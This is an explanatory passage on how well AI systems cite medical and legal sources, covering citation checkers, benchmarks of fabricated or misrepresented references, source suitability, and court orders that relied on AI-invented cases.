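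The checker treated each answer and its explanation as one claim. It cut the trial report into passages of 1,400 characters and used BM25 to find the five that best matched the claim. GPT-5 then decided whether those passages supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and quoted the relevant text.

The models mostly reached the right judgments, but the checker found support for only 60% to 65% of the claims, depending on the model. The study's summary gives an accuracy of 90% to 98% when the form's finer grades are reduced to two categories. That range leaves out two of the form's five parts, on missing data and on how the trial measured its outcomes, where accuracy was 78% to 83%. With two categories, GPT-5 matched the reviewers on every trial's overall risk of bias, but the checker found support for only about 63% of those judgments.

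### Did the checker miss the evidence?

Weak retrieval by the checker probably explains part of this gap. Five passages of 1,400 characters come to about 1,000 words, a small part of most trial reports. Liang and colleagues tested the checker with one, three and five passages, and it found more support with each increase. They did not test more than five, so it is unclear where the gains would stop.

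Liang and colleagues doubt that retrieval was the main cause, because the best passages had similar BM25 scores for all three models. Retrieval therefore can't account for the differences between the models, but the search could still have been equally weak for all of them. A high BM25 score also means only that a passage shares words with the claim.

Some correct claims may be impossible to confirm by checking only five passages. The form allows the answer "no information", for example when a report does not explain how the researchers assigned patients to groups. Five passages cannot show that this explanation is missing from the rest of the report. A doctor would have the same problem checking a claim that a guideline sets no upper age limit.

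The writing model also affected the results. When GPT-5 filled in the forms with minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7%, while the retrieval scores hardly changed. So the checker was detecting real differences in claim quality. The unsupported share of 35% to 40% is best read as the share this checker could not confirm, and the share that the full reports fail to support may be much lower.

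The study also provides evidence against relying on embedding scores. The median similarity between the explanation and the best passage was 0.49 for supported claims and 0.46 for the others. A threshold between values this close would let many unsupported claims through or delete many supported ones.

### Five kinds of error in legal citations

Legal citations contain several parts that can each be wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents a test built around five kinds of error that the researchers had seen in real court filings. The test has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written filings were common. The researchers put errors into half of these excerpts. In the other 300 texts, a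 language model stated what a case decided, and it was right in 42.

GPT-5 checked 390 of the texts as an agent. It could look up citations in CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions, read the decisions and search the web, for up to 30 steps per text. The team also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. The table gives an example of each error and the share that each agent found, which is its recall:

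| Error | Original | Altered | GPT-5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Wrong words in a quotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
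| Case does not support the statement | A rule without a geographical limit | The same rule, limited to Kansas law | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with tools and 58.2% without them. The perfect score for non-existent cases may overstate its ability, because the team invented the names of whole series of law reports. A fake like *Varghese*, with a page number from a real series, belongs in the second row, but GPT-5 caught every error in that row too.

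Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, mainly because many free copies of decisions don't show the official page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 also missed one in six statements that the cited case did not support. These errors are probably the most harmful because they change what the law appears to be.

Using its steps better would have helped GPT-5. Of the missed errors the team studied in detail, GPT-5 missed 36.7% because it reached the step limit before checking the citation. In 39.7% of the texts, it looked up the same citation more than once. The excerpts had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000.

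### Six false alarms in ten

GPT-5's F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 55.0%. Precision is the share of its flags that were right. F1 and recall are enough to work it out:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.41

Liu and colleagues report the same figure, 40.8%. This is the share of GPT-5's flags that were right, where each flag marks a piece of text such as a citation, a quotation or a statement of what a case decided. A flag counted as right if it contained the altered text or lay inside it. About six in ten flags were therefore false alarms. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 raised about 207 flags, of which 84 were right and 123 were wrong.

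A lawyer may still find it worthwhile to check that many false alarms, but a system that automatically deleted everything GPT-5 flagged would remove more correct text than incorrect text. In a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. If about one in sixteen were wrong instead, and GPT-5 still flagged correct text just as often, only about one flag in eight would be right.

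Many false alarms came from gaps in the free archive. The texts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, often because they used numbers from the subscription databases Westlaw and Lexis. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Opus 4.8 flagged 14. GPT-5 did better than Gemini partly because it looked for other evidence, such as another court document that cited the same case.

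Opus 4.8 had the best F1 score, 68.8%. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall was 62.8%, so it missed more than a third of the errors. It raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. Some flags exposed mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the team added these to its list of real errors.

### Fabricated cases in eight versions of ChatGPT

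Better models have not removed the need for such checks. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They based the requests on real filings that contained AI errors. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, counting a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number.

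The share of case citations that were fabricated fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. The documents had about 11 citations on average. If errors were independent, a document with that many would have a 13% chance of containing at least one fabricated case at GPT-4o's rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's.

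These rates cover only the first two rows of the table above. The team did not check whether the real cases supported what the documents claimed, so the full error rates are probably higher.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker built on a language model also draws on what it learned in training. If most texts about tarvolin give the old dose of 5 mg, the model that wrote "5 mg" and the model that checks it may both treat the figure as plausible. Using two different models helps only when their mistakes differ. In Demir's test, a wrong holding still got past both models in 9.4% of the items.

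In the trial study, GPT-5 checked claims it had written itself, which could have biased the results in its favour. Liang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as the checker. GPT-3.5 found less support on most topics and more often labelled a claim out of scope, but it is a much weaker model, so the comparison does not show whether GPT-5 favoured its own claims. Models do not always favour their own work. In *OpenBioRQ*, GLM-5.1 judged that 56.7% of its own 97 real citations led to the wrong paper, a higher rate than it found for the two other models. The second judge, Opus 4.7, put GLM's rate at 64.9%.

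The citation itself can mislead a checker. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) attached real or invented citations to claims and gave the claims to seven models. On average across claim types, both kinds of citation raised every model's error rate, although some models became more careful in particular conditions. The effect was smallest for legal claims. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the checker the passage without the source's title or journal name.

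Another safeguard is to require the checker to quote the source. Liang and colleagues' checker had to copy the words that justified its verdict, and an ordinary program can confirm that those words appear in the source. A model or a person still has to decide whether the quotation proves the claim. The best way to test the checker is still to compare it with people, as Fan and colleagues did with their judge and two students.

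### Sources behind a paywall

Many medical papers and legal databases require a subscription. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks scientific manuscripts, found a full PDF for 57.6% of 992 references, and 93% of the downloaded files were the right paper, so it could read the correct source for about 54% of the references. Rao and colleagues cite a study in which a checker called BibAgent was almost always right when it could open the source, but was right 66% to 80% of the time when the source was behind a paywall.

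A checker without the full paper often has to rely on the abstract. That may be enough to confirm a trial's main result, but probably not a dose for patients with kidney disease or a side effect in a small group. In Naboulsi's tests, the judge could not reach a verdict on 101 of 2,786 medical citations that a database lookup had accepted. For at least 27 of these, a website had refused access. With legal citations, the judge tended to confirm quickly that a case of that name existed and check nothing further.

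If the checker treats every source it cannot open as missing, it will reject good citations, as Gemini did with cases outside CourtListener. If it assumes that these sources are fine, it will accept bad ones. A separate label for claims it could not check avoids both errors and lets readers see which claims they need to check themselves.

That label is most useful to someone who can get the document. People without a lawyer usually have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, and Liu and colleagues argue that this leaves the people most likely to rely on AI least able to check it. They call for free access to all case law. Canada comes closer to that with CanLII, a free public database that covers nearly all court decisions since 2001. One Canadian ruling described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII".

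## Comparing several sources and judging which to trust

An entailment check cannot show that a source is wrong, out of date or about a different situation. To catch these problems, a system can cross-reference, which means looking for other sources that confirm the claim. It can also judge whether each source is a good one for the question.

### When two sources count as one

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks it up. Suppose also that a typical source states the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so that it favours the claim four to one. Two sources that both state the claim then change the odds like this:

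odds afterwards = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂

Here *r*₁ is how strongly the first source favours the claim, and *r*₂ is how much the second adds once the first is known. If the two sources are independent, the odds become 1 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1. If the second copied the first, it would repeat the claim whether or not the claim was true, so *r*₂ is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Many real sources are only partly independent. If the second source copies the first half of the time and otherwise does its own research, it repeats a true claim 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and a false one 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so *r*₂ is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

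| Sources | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two sources, one copied from the other | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two sources, the second copying half of the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| One source and nine copies of it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent sources that disagree | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Sources can depend on one another without sharing any wording. A guideline, a review article and a news story about tarvolin may all rest on the same trial, and ten court judgments may take a rule from the same earlier decision. A system therefore has to follow references back to where a claim started and count those origins instead of the documents that repeat it.

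In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer cited two fictitious cases in a filing, and the trial court's order then relied on the same two, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). Anyone comparing the documents would have found that the judge and the lawyer agreed, but the same lawyer appears to have drafted the order, so it was not independent confirmation. The appeals court suspected that AI was involved but made no finding about how the cases got into the order.

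When sources disagree, a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. If three websites still give tarvolin's old dose of 5 mg and the current guideline gives 2.5 mg, the vote favours the old dose. A better system looks for the reason the sources differ, such as a newer edition or a different group of patients.

### A test of 761,495 citations

*Verified Misguidance*, published in May 2026, tested how accurately AI systems report their sources and how suitable those sources are. Its dataset, CiteTrace, starts with 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The researchers took 400 questions from each of 28 communities, on subjects from medicine and law to cooking and bicycles. They chose communities where good answers need expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answers.

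Ten models with web search answered every question between 26 March and 9 April 2026. Their instructions did not specify which sources to prefer or how many to cite. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, classified each citation. Each received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

Of the citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity because the page did not contain what the answer attributed to it, and 27.1% failed on suitability because that type of publisher was not credible on the subject. Another 5.1% failed because the page's purpose did not fit the question, such as an advertisement cited for a fact.

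The suitability scores come from a fixed table, which the researchers compared with ratings from 100 specialists. These are some of its rows:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
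| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Of the citations, 19.8% failed only on suitability. An entailment check would pass one of these, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 accurately reported what a fitness app's blog said about the risks of exercising after giving blood.

In most fidelity failures, the main claim was nowhere on the cited page. This happened in 24.5% of all citations, and in another 6.1% the claim came from a part of the page about something else. The failure rate excludes the 7.1% of citations that overstated the page and the 1.1% that contradicted it. With those included, 38.8% of citations misrepresented their source.

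Some of the failures the study counted are doubtful. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 survived, and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The study counts this as fabricated because the figure is not on the cited page. But the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which works out to 99.4% survival. GPT-4o-mini's fidelity grades matched those of human readers 90.5% of the time in a sample of 200 citations.

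### Accurate reports of unsuitable sources

Models that reported their sources accurately tended to choose worse ones. The last column gives the share of answers with at least one citation that failed on fidelity, suitability or purpose.

| Model | Misrepresented its source | Unsuitable source | Answers with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
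| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and 5.3% from blogs and social media. For Sonnet 4.6, the shares were 11.8% and 34.5%.

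Claude's low rates in the first column may make it look better than it is. The study graded the text in a data field called "cited_text", and Anthropic's citation software copies quotations directly from the source into that field. In the blood donation example, the text graded as Haiku's own sentence matches the blog almost word for word. If this happened often, the study partly compared web pages with themselves. For models from OpenAI, xAI (which makes Grok) and Perplexity (which makes Sonar), the study graded the two sentences before each citation. One of those sentences may have had nothing to do with the source, which would make these models look worse.

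The trade-off still appears among the other eight models when Claude is excluded. But the ten models come from only five companies, and the study does not show that choosing better sources causes a model to misreport them.

The paper gives the share of users who encounter a misleading citation as up to 96% in its summary and up to 90% in its introduction. The detailed results support the higher figure, but as a share of answers, not users. Rates ranged from 71% to 96% across models.

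### Medicine, law and finance

In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations came from unsuitable sources, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. Part of this gap comes from the scoring table, which is stricter for these three subjects. A blog scores 1 in medicine and 4 in everyday life. No type of source can score below 3 in three of the other subjects (everyday life, shopping and travel, and social and professional matters), so no citation there can fail. Without them, the rate for the other subjects rises to about 31%. The stricter standard is reasonable, since bad medical advice does more harm than a bad recipe, but the figures do not show that models search much more carelessly on medical questions.

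When asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models concluded that ordinary fish oil contains a negligible amount. None of the Claude models' six citations misrepresented its source, but 80% to 100% of those from Google's and Perplexity's models did. A user who compared the chatbots' answers would have seen that they agreed, but not which ones cited their sources accurately. Models also learn from many of the same texts, so ten matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

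### The search system matters more than the model

Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in how suitable the ten models' sources were, and 88% of the variation in how faithfully the models represented them. The researchers attribute this mainly to each company's search system, which determines which pages its models receive. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources about half as often as its ordinary model, but cited unsuitable ones slightly more often. Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, scored within two percentage points of it on both measures.

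These percentages describe differences among models, but which model wrote an answer explains only about 4% of the variation in suitability between individual citations and 9% of the variation in fidelity. The study also could not separate the effect of a company's search system from that of its training methods, which its models may share. Still, a developer who wants better sources has more reason to change the search, for example by excluding blogs on medical questions, than to buy a larger model from the same company.

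The researchers could read only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and they call their failure rates lower bounds. They could not open 68% of the addresses on forums and 55% of those on blogs and social media, so the true share of unsuitable sources may be higher. But they also could not read PDFs, which are often research papers or official documents, and leaving those out raises the measured share. The rates are therefore better read as estimates than as lower bounds, and they apply to the search systems of spring 2026, which companies change often.

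### When a legal source is valid for a claim

A publisher's type says little about whether a legal source fits a particular claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz call a claim warranted if its source meets five conditions:

| Condition | How a citation can fail it |
|---|---|
| The source exists. | The case is real, but the quoted words are not in it. |
| It supports the claim. | It gives the usual deadline, but the claim concerns an exception. |
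| It applies to this situation. | A California trial court's order is cited as binding in a housing dispute in British Columbia. |
| It is current on the relevant date. | The answer relies on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court has overruled. |
| It has the legal force the answer gives it. | A judge's passing remark appears as the court's decision. |

Whether a legal source applies can depend on the type of court, the parties and the stage of the case, as well as the place. In Taranukhin and Shwartz's appeal example, the 30-day deadline applies to someone who sued a private company but not to someone who sued a federal agency. A system without information about the parties cannot determine whether the source it cites applies.

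Overruled decisions are hard to detect because overruling does not change their text. *Casey* still contains the rule that a state may not place an undue burden on abortion, and nothing in it shows that *Dobbs* later overruled it. Cross-referencing can make the error worse, since many older decisions applied *Casey* and a search may return several of them. The system needs a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each case.

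The last condition separates a holding from an aside. Suppose a Westmark court decides a dispute over a filing fee and mentions that home tenants have 14 days to appeal an eviction. The deadline did not affect the decision, so the remark does not bind other courts, although a lawyer may cite it as persuasive. A claim that tenants have 14 days would still pass an entailment check because the judge wrote those words.

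Sometimes a system should ask the user for more information. In one of the paper's examples, a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating asks how many days there are to file a claim. The deadline varies by location, so a good system would explain how repair requests usually work and ask where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord. If valid authorities conflict, it should report the conflict instead of presenting one side as settled law.

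To try out their conditions, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six legal questions and labelled the 42 claim-source pairs in them. For each question, one answer was confident and based on a real, relevant source, and by their labels five of these six answers failed. They had designed the questions to produce such failures, so the result shows that the labels can separate a relevant source from a valid one, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems confuse the two. They estimate that a proper test of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

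### Old guidelines, retracted papers and weak studies

A superseded medical guideline resembles an overruled case, because an old copy doesn't show that a newer edition exists. Journals retract, or withdraw, papers, often because of a serious error or misconduct, but copies can remain online without any notice. A system needs an up-to-date record of editions and retractions to recognise either problem.

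A study can also be current and honestly reported but too weak to support the claim. Suppose that in one study, patients who took the drug tarvolin had fewer strokes than patients who did not. If doctors had mostly prescribed it to healthier people, the drug may have had no effect on strokes. A randomised trial reduces this problem by assigning patients to the drug or a placebo by chance. An AI system that cites the non-randomised study for "tarvolin prevents strokes" has chosen the wrong kind of evidence, even if that claim appears in the study's summary.

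CiteTrace's suitability score gives every peer-reviewed medical paper a 5, so it cannot detect outdated guidelines, retracted papers or weak studies, and the 27.1% leaves them out. Models may be able to help identify weak studies. In the trial study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-5 mostly agreed with human reviewers about each trial's risk of bias, although the checker could not confirm many of GPT-5's reasons.

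A retraction can also affect sources that depend on the retracted work. If a review included a trial that a journal later retracted, and a guideline relied on the review, the retraction may weaken all three. A system that checks only whether the guideline is current would miss this.

### An invented disease

People can also plant false material in a collection on purpose. For the bixonimania experiment, the team published two blog posts in early 2024 along with the two fake studies, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A search could therefore find four documents that all came from one team. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it. Some of these answers responded to questions about bixonimania, and others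 to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention it.

The fake studies contained obvious warnings. The lead author's invented name means "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* adds that the funding supposedly came from the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and the "Galactic Triad". A system that retrieves single passages could easily miss these warnings, because a passage about symptoms may not include the names of the authors or funders.

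Some scientists also cited the fake studies, apparently without reading them. Each citation makes the disease look better established, and a program that counts sources would treat it as further confirmation. The preprint server has since removed both studies, but removing them does not correct the papers that cite them. The chatbots' answers are examples from 2024, so they do not show how often current systems would make this mistake.

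### False material in court rulings

Official documents can contain invented material. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who are not in the court record. Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which the court then published by mistake.

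Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited an appeals court case that does not exist. A news outlet had questioned that citation in the same month. The court also removed the original order from public access, and the appeals judges could read it only because state officials had attached a copy to a later filing. In October 2026 the appeals judges cancelled a later order by Wingate that blocked the law, and moved the case to another judge.

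A similar problem arose in New Jersey, where a law school intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for research. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that the resulting order contained made-up quotations. Neals withdrew the order after someone alerted his office, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

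CiteTrace would give all of these orders its top suitability score because they are official legal documents. To catch the errors, a system has to look up the cases and quotations a ruling relies on, as it would for a lawyer's brief.

The Georgia appeals court checked *Johnson v. Johnson*, which the husband's lawyer had cited to claim attorney's fees for the appeal. The judges searched for the case by name and citation and found nothing. They then searched for its supposed holding and could not find that either, because Georgia courts had ruled the opposite for more than 30 years.

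## What tests in medicine show

On average, retrieval improves medical answers. A 2025 meta-analysis of studies that compared language models with and without RAG on clinical tasks found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of RAG (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A model that gets 70% of questions right has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of 3.15, or 76% right. The ends of the interval give 74% and 78%.

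This average covers different tasks and models, so it can't predict the effect on a particular system. It also includes only systems from 2025 or earlier. In Kim and colleagues' tests, which included newer models, ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of nine models.

How much retrieval helps depends heavily on whether the document collection contains the answer. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) reports that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52.2% to 65.6% on 488 medical questions in Swedish. But the team that ran the test also wrote the benchmark, so it knew the questions' topics and could add documents to match. The team warns that the result does not show that retrieval makes a model safe for clinical use.

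*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026) instead found that two models, Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, scored slightly lower on reading comprehension, reasoning and recall when they received excerpts from HIV guidelines. Sometimes they declined to answer because the excerpts lacked the information. One such question was which cells HIV mainly infects, a textbook fact that a clinical guideline may not need to include. When the researchers excluded the questions on which a model had reported such a gap, retrieval improved Llama's answers to complex questions but still worsened its answers to simple ones. That comparison makes retrieval look better than it would in a clinic, because a doctor doesn't know beforehand which questions the guidelines cover.

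### SourceCheckup

A higher score does not show that the sources support the answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested this with a program called SourceCheckup. It works in four steps, which Stanford HAI describes for an earlier version from 2024:

1. The program writes medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for physicians from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
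2. The model under test answers each question and gives its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into statements.
4. GPT-4 judges whether the sources support each statement.

SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supports it, even if the model cited a different source for it. A reader who opens the citation beside a statement may therefore find less support than SourceCheckup's figures suggest. ALCE's citation recall is stricter because it counts only support from the passages cited for that sentence.

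Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and sources to test GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus 88% of the time, more often than the physicians agreed with one another. So some of its apparent errors were probably cases where doctors also disagree.

The published study tested seven models on 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. These unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of the answers, because if each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with only five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one.

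In the 2024 version, which tested five models on 1,200 questions, GPT-4 with retrieval had almost the same rates. GPT-4o showed no visible improvement over it, although the two tests used different sets of questions. Google's Gemini Pro did much worse in 2024, with about 10% of its answers fully supported.

The earlier test also checked separately whether cited sources existed and whether they supported the answers. Four of the five models gave many web addresses that didn't work. The fifth, GPT-4 with retrieval, did not have this problem, but it still seriously misrepresented some sources. In one answer, it wrote that the official criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups. The source it cited had concluded that "the assumed equal impact of each criterion lacks support in the findings."

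These models are now far behind the best. The closest newer evidence is Fan and colleagues' test from early 2026, in which 29% of cited medical claims failed even for the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. This shows that unsupported medical claims were still common in leading models from late 2025. We can't use the results to measure how much models improved after GPT-4o, because the questions were deliberately hard and the judge applied different rules.

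### Thousands of references from OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a search tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature and lists its references. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) note in their review *OpenEvidence* that the tool is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada, and that advertising pays for it. The company licenses material from several large publishers, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane.

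In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from influential journals.

If references were fabricated independently, finding none among 4,979 would put an upper limit of about 0.06% on the share that are fabricated. This limit is the share *p* at which the chance of finding none among *n* references, (1 − *p*)^*n*, drops to 5%, which happens when *p* is about 3/*n*. But the references in one answer come from the same search, so they are not independent. Counting prompts instead gives a more cautious estimate that fewer than about 2% of prompts like these would lead to an answer with a fabricated reference.

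This is strong evidence that OpenEvidence cites real papers, at least for questions of this kind. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the papers support the tool's clinical claims. In the 2024 SourceCheckup test, GPT-4 with retrieval also gave working links, but about 30% of its statements had no support.

### References from ChatGPT

General chatbots have done worse on the easier task of giving correct references. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from four American orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions in February and March 2026 and requested references. They checked the 2,736 references it gave against PubMed.

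The researchers counted 7.1% of the references as fabricated. Only 49.3% were correct in every detail, and 28 of the 350 answers (8%) had a completely correct list. The most common errors were a wrong PubMed number (37.3% of references) and a wrong title (30.7%). ChatGPT sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies or gave a number that was one digit off.

Errors clustered here too. About one answer in 12 had only correct references. Answers had about eight references on average, so if each reference had an independent 49.3% chance of being correct, only about one answer in 250 would have had no errors. Most answers contained no fabricated references, while the worst contained seven.

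The 7.1% may include real papers from journals outside PubMed, because Bernstein and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if the study did not exist, if PubMed did not list it, or if its PubMed number belonged to no paper. Only one student checked each reference. The 49.3% is an upper limit on the share of useful references, because nobody checked whether the papers supported the recommendations.

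ChatGPT could search the web during this test, but the students did not record when it did. Some answers may have come partly or wholly from the model's memory, so the result can't show how well ChatGPT cites when it searches.

Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, turned web search on. In one session in March 2026, they asked ChatGPT-5.3 how to treat open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound. It described 15 steps. They then asked for three PubMed references for each step, and the two of them, both orthopaedic surgeons, graded the 45 results:

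| Result | References | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in every detail | 11 (24.4%) | 4 |
| Real, but with an error in the details | 19 (42.2%) | 19 |
| Not verifiable as a PubMed article | 15 (33.3%) | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 36 |

The last column follows from the paper's scores. ChatGPT cited the same review article for eight of the 15 steps, and that article accounted for eight of the 11 correct references.

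The one-third that the surgeons could not verify includes books and guidelines, which may be real and useful but are not the PubMed articles they had asked for, so it is not a fabrication rate. A single session is also weak evidence of ChatGPT-5.3's average performance, as Kutluay and Kondil point out.

All 30 of the verifiable references were relevant to the step they were cited for. Relevance is a weaker test than whether a reference supports the claim, since an article on antibiotics for open fractures is relevant even if it recommends a different antibiotic than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT looked for the references only after writing its advice, so they can't show where the advice came from.

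The difference from OpenEvidence is probably partly due to how the systems produce references. A tool that copies the authors, title and number from a database record will get them right unless the record is wrong, while a model that writes these details itself can make mistakes even if it has just found the right paper. But the studies used different prompts and definitions, and a direct comparison would require testing both systems on the same questions.

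### Two studies with opposite winners

Two studies in June 2026 came to opposite conclusions about whether doctors prefer the answers of a specialised tool. In the first, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on every part. On US licensing exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

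One reviewer saw "fundamental flaws" in the first version, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) reports that reviewers worried the general models had seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians, three per answer, graded the responses without knowing which system had written them, and the general models again did better.

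OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said they had earlier asked for access to its software for an in-house medical AI, and it had refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate objected that others could not reproduce the test because the team had released only a sample of the 100 questions.

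Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Physicians from the matching specialty saw two unlabelled answers side by side and chose the better one, or called them about equal. A system's win difference is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, in percentage points:

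| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of their comparisons, lost in 14.7%, and tied in the rest. Answer length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

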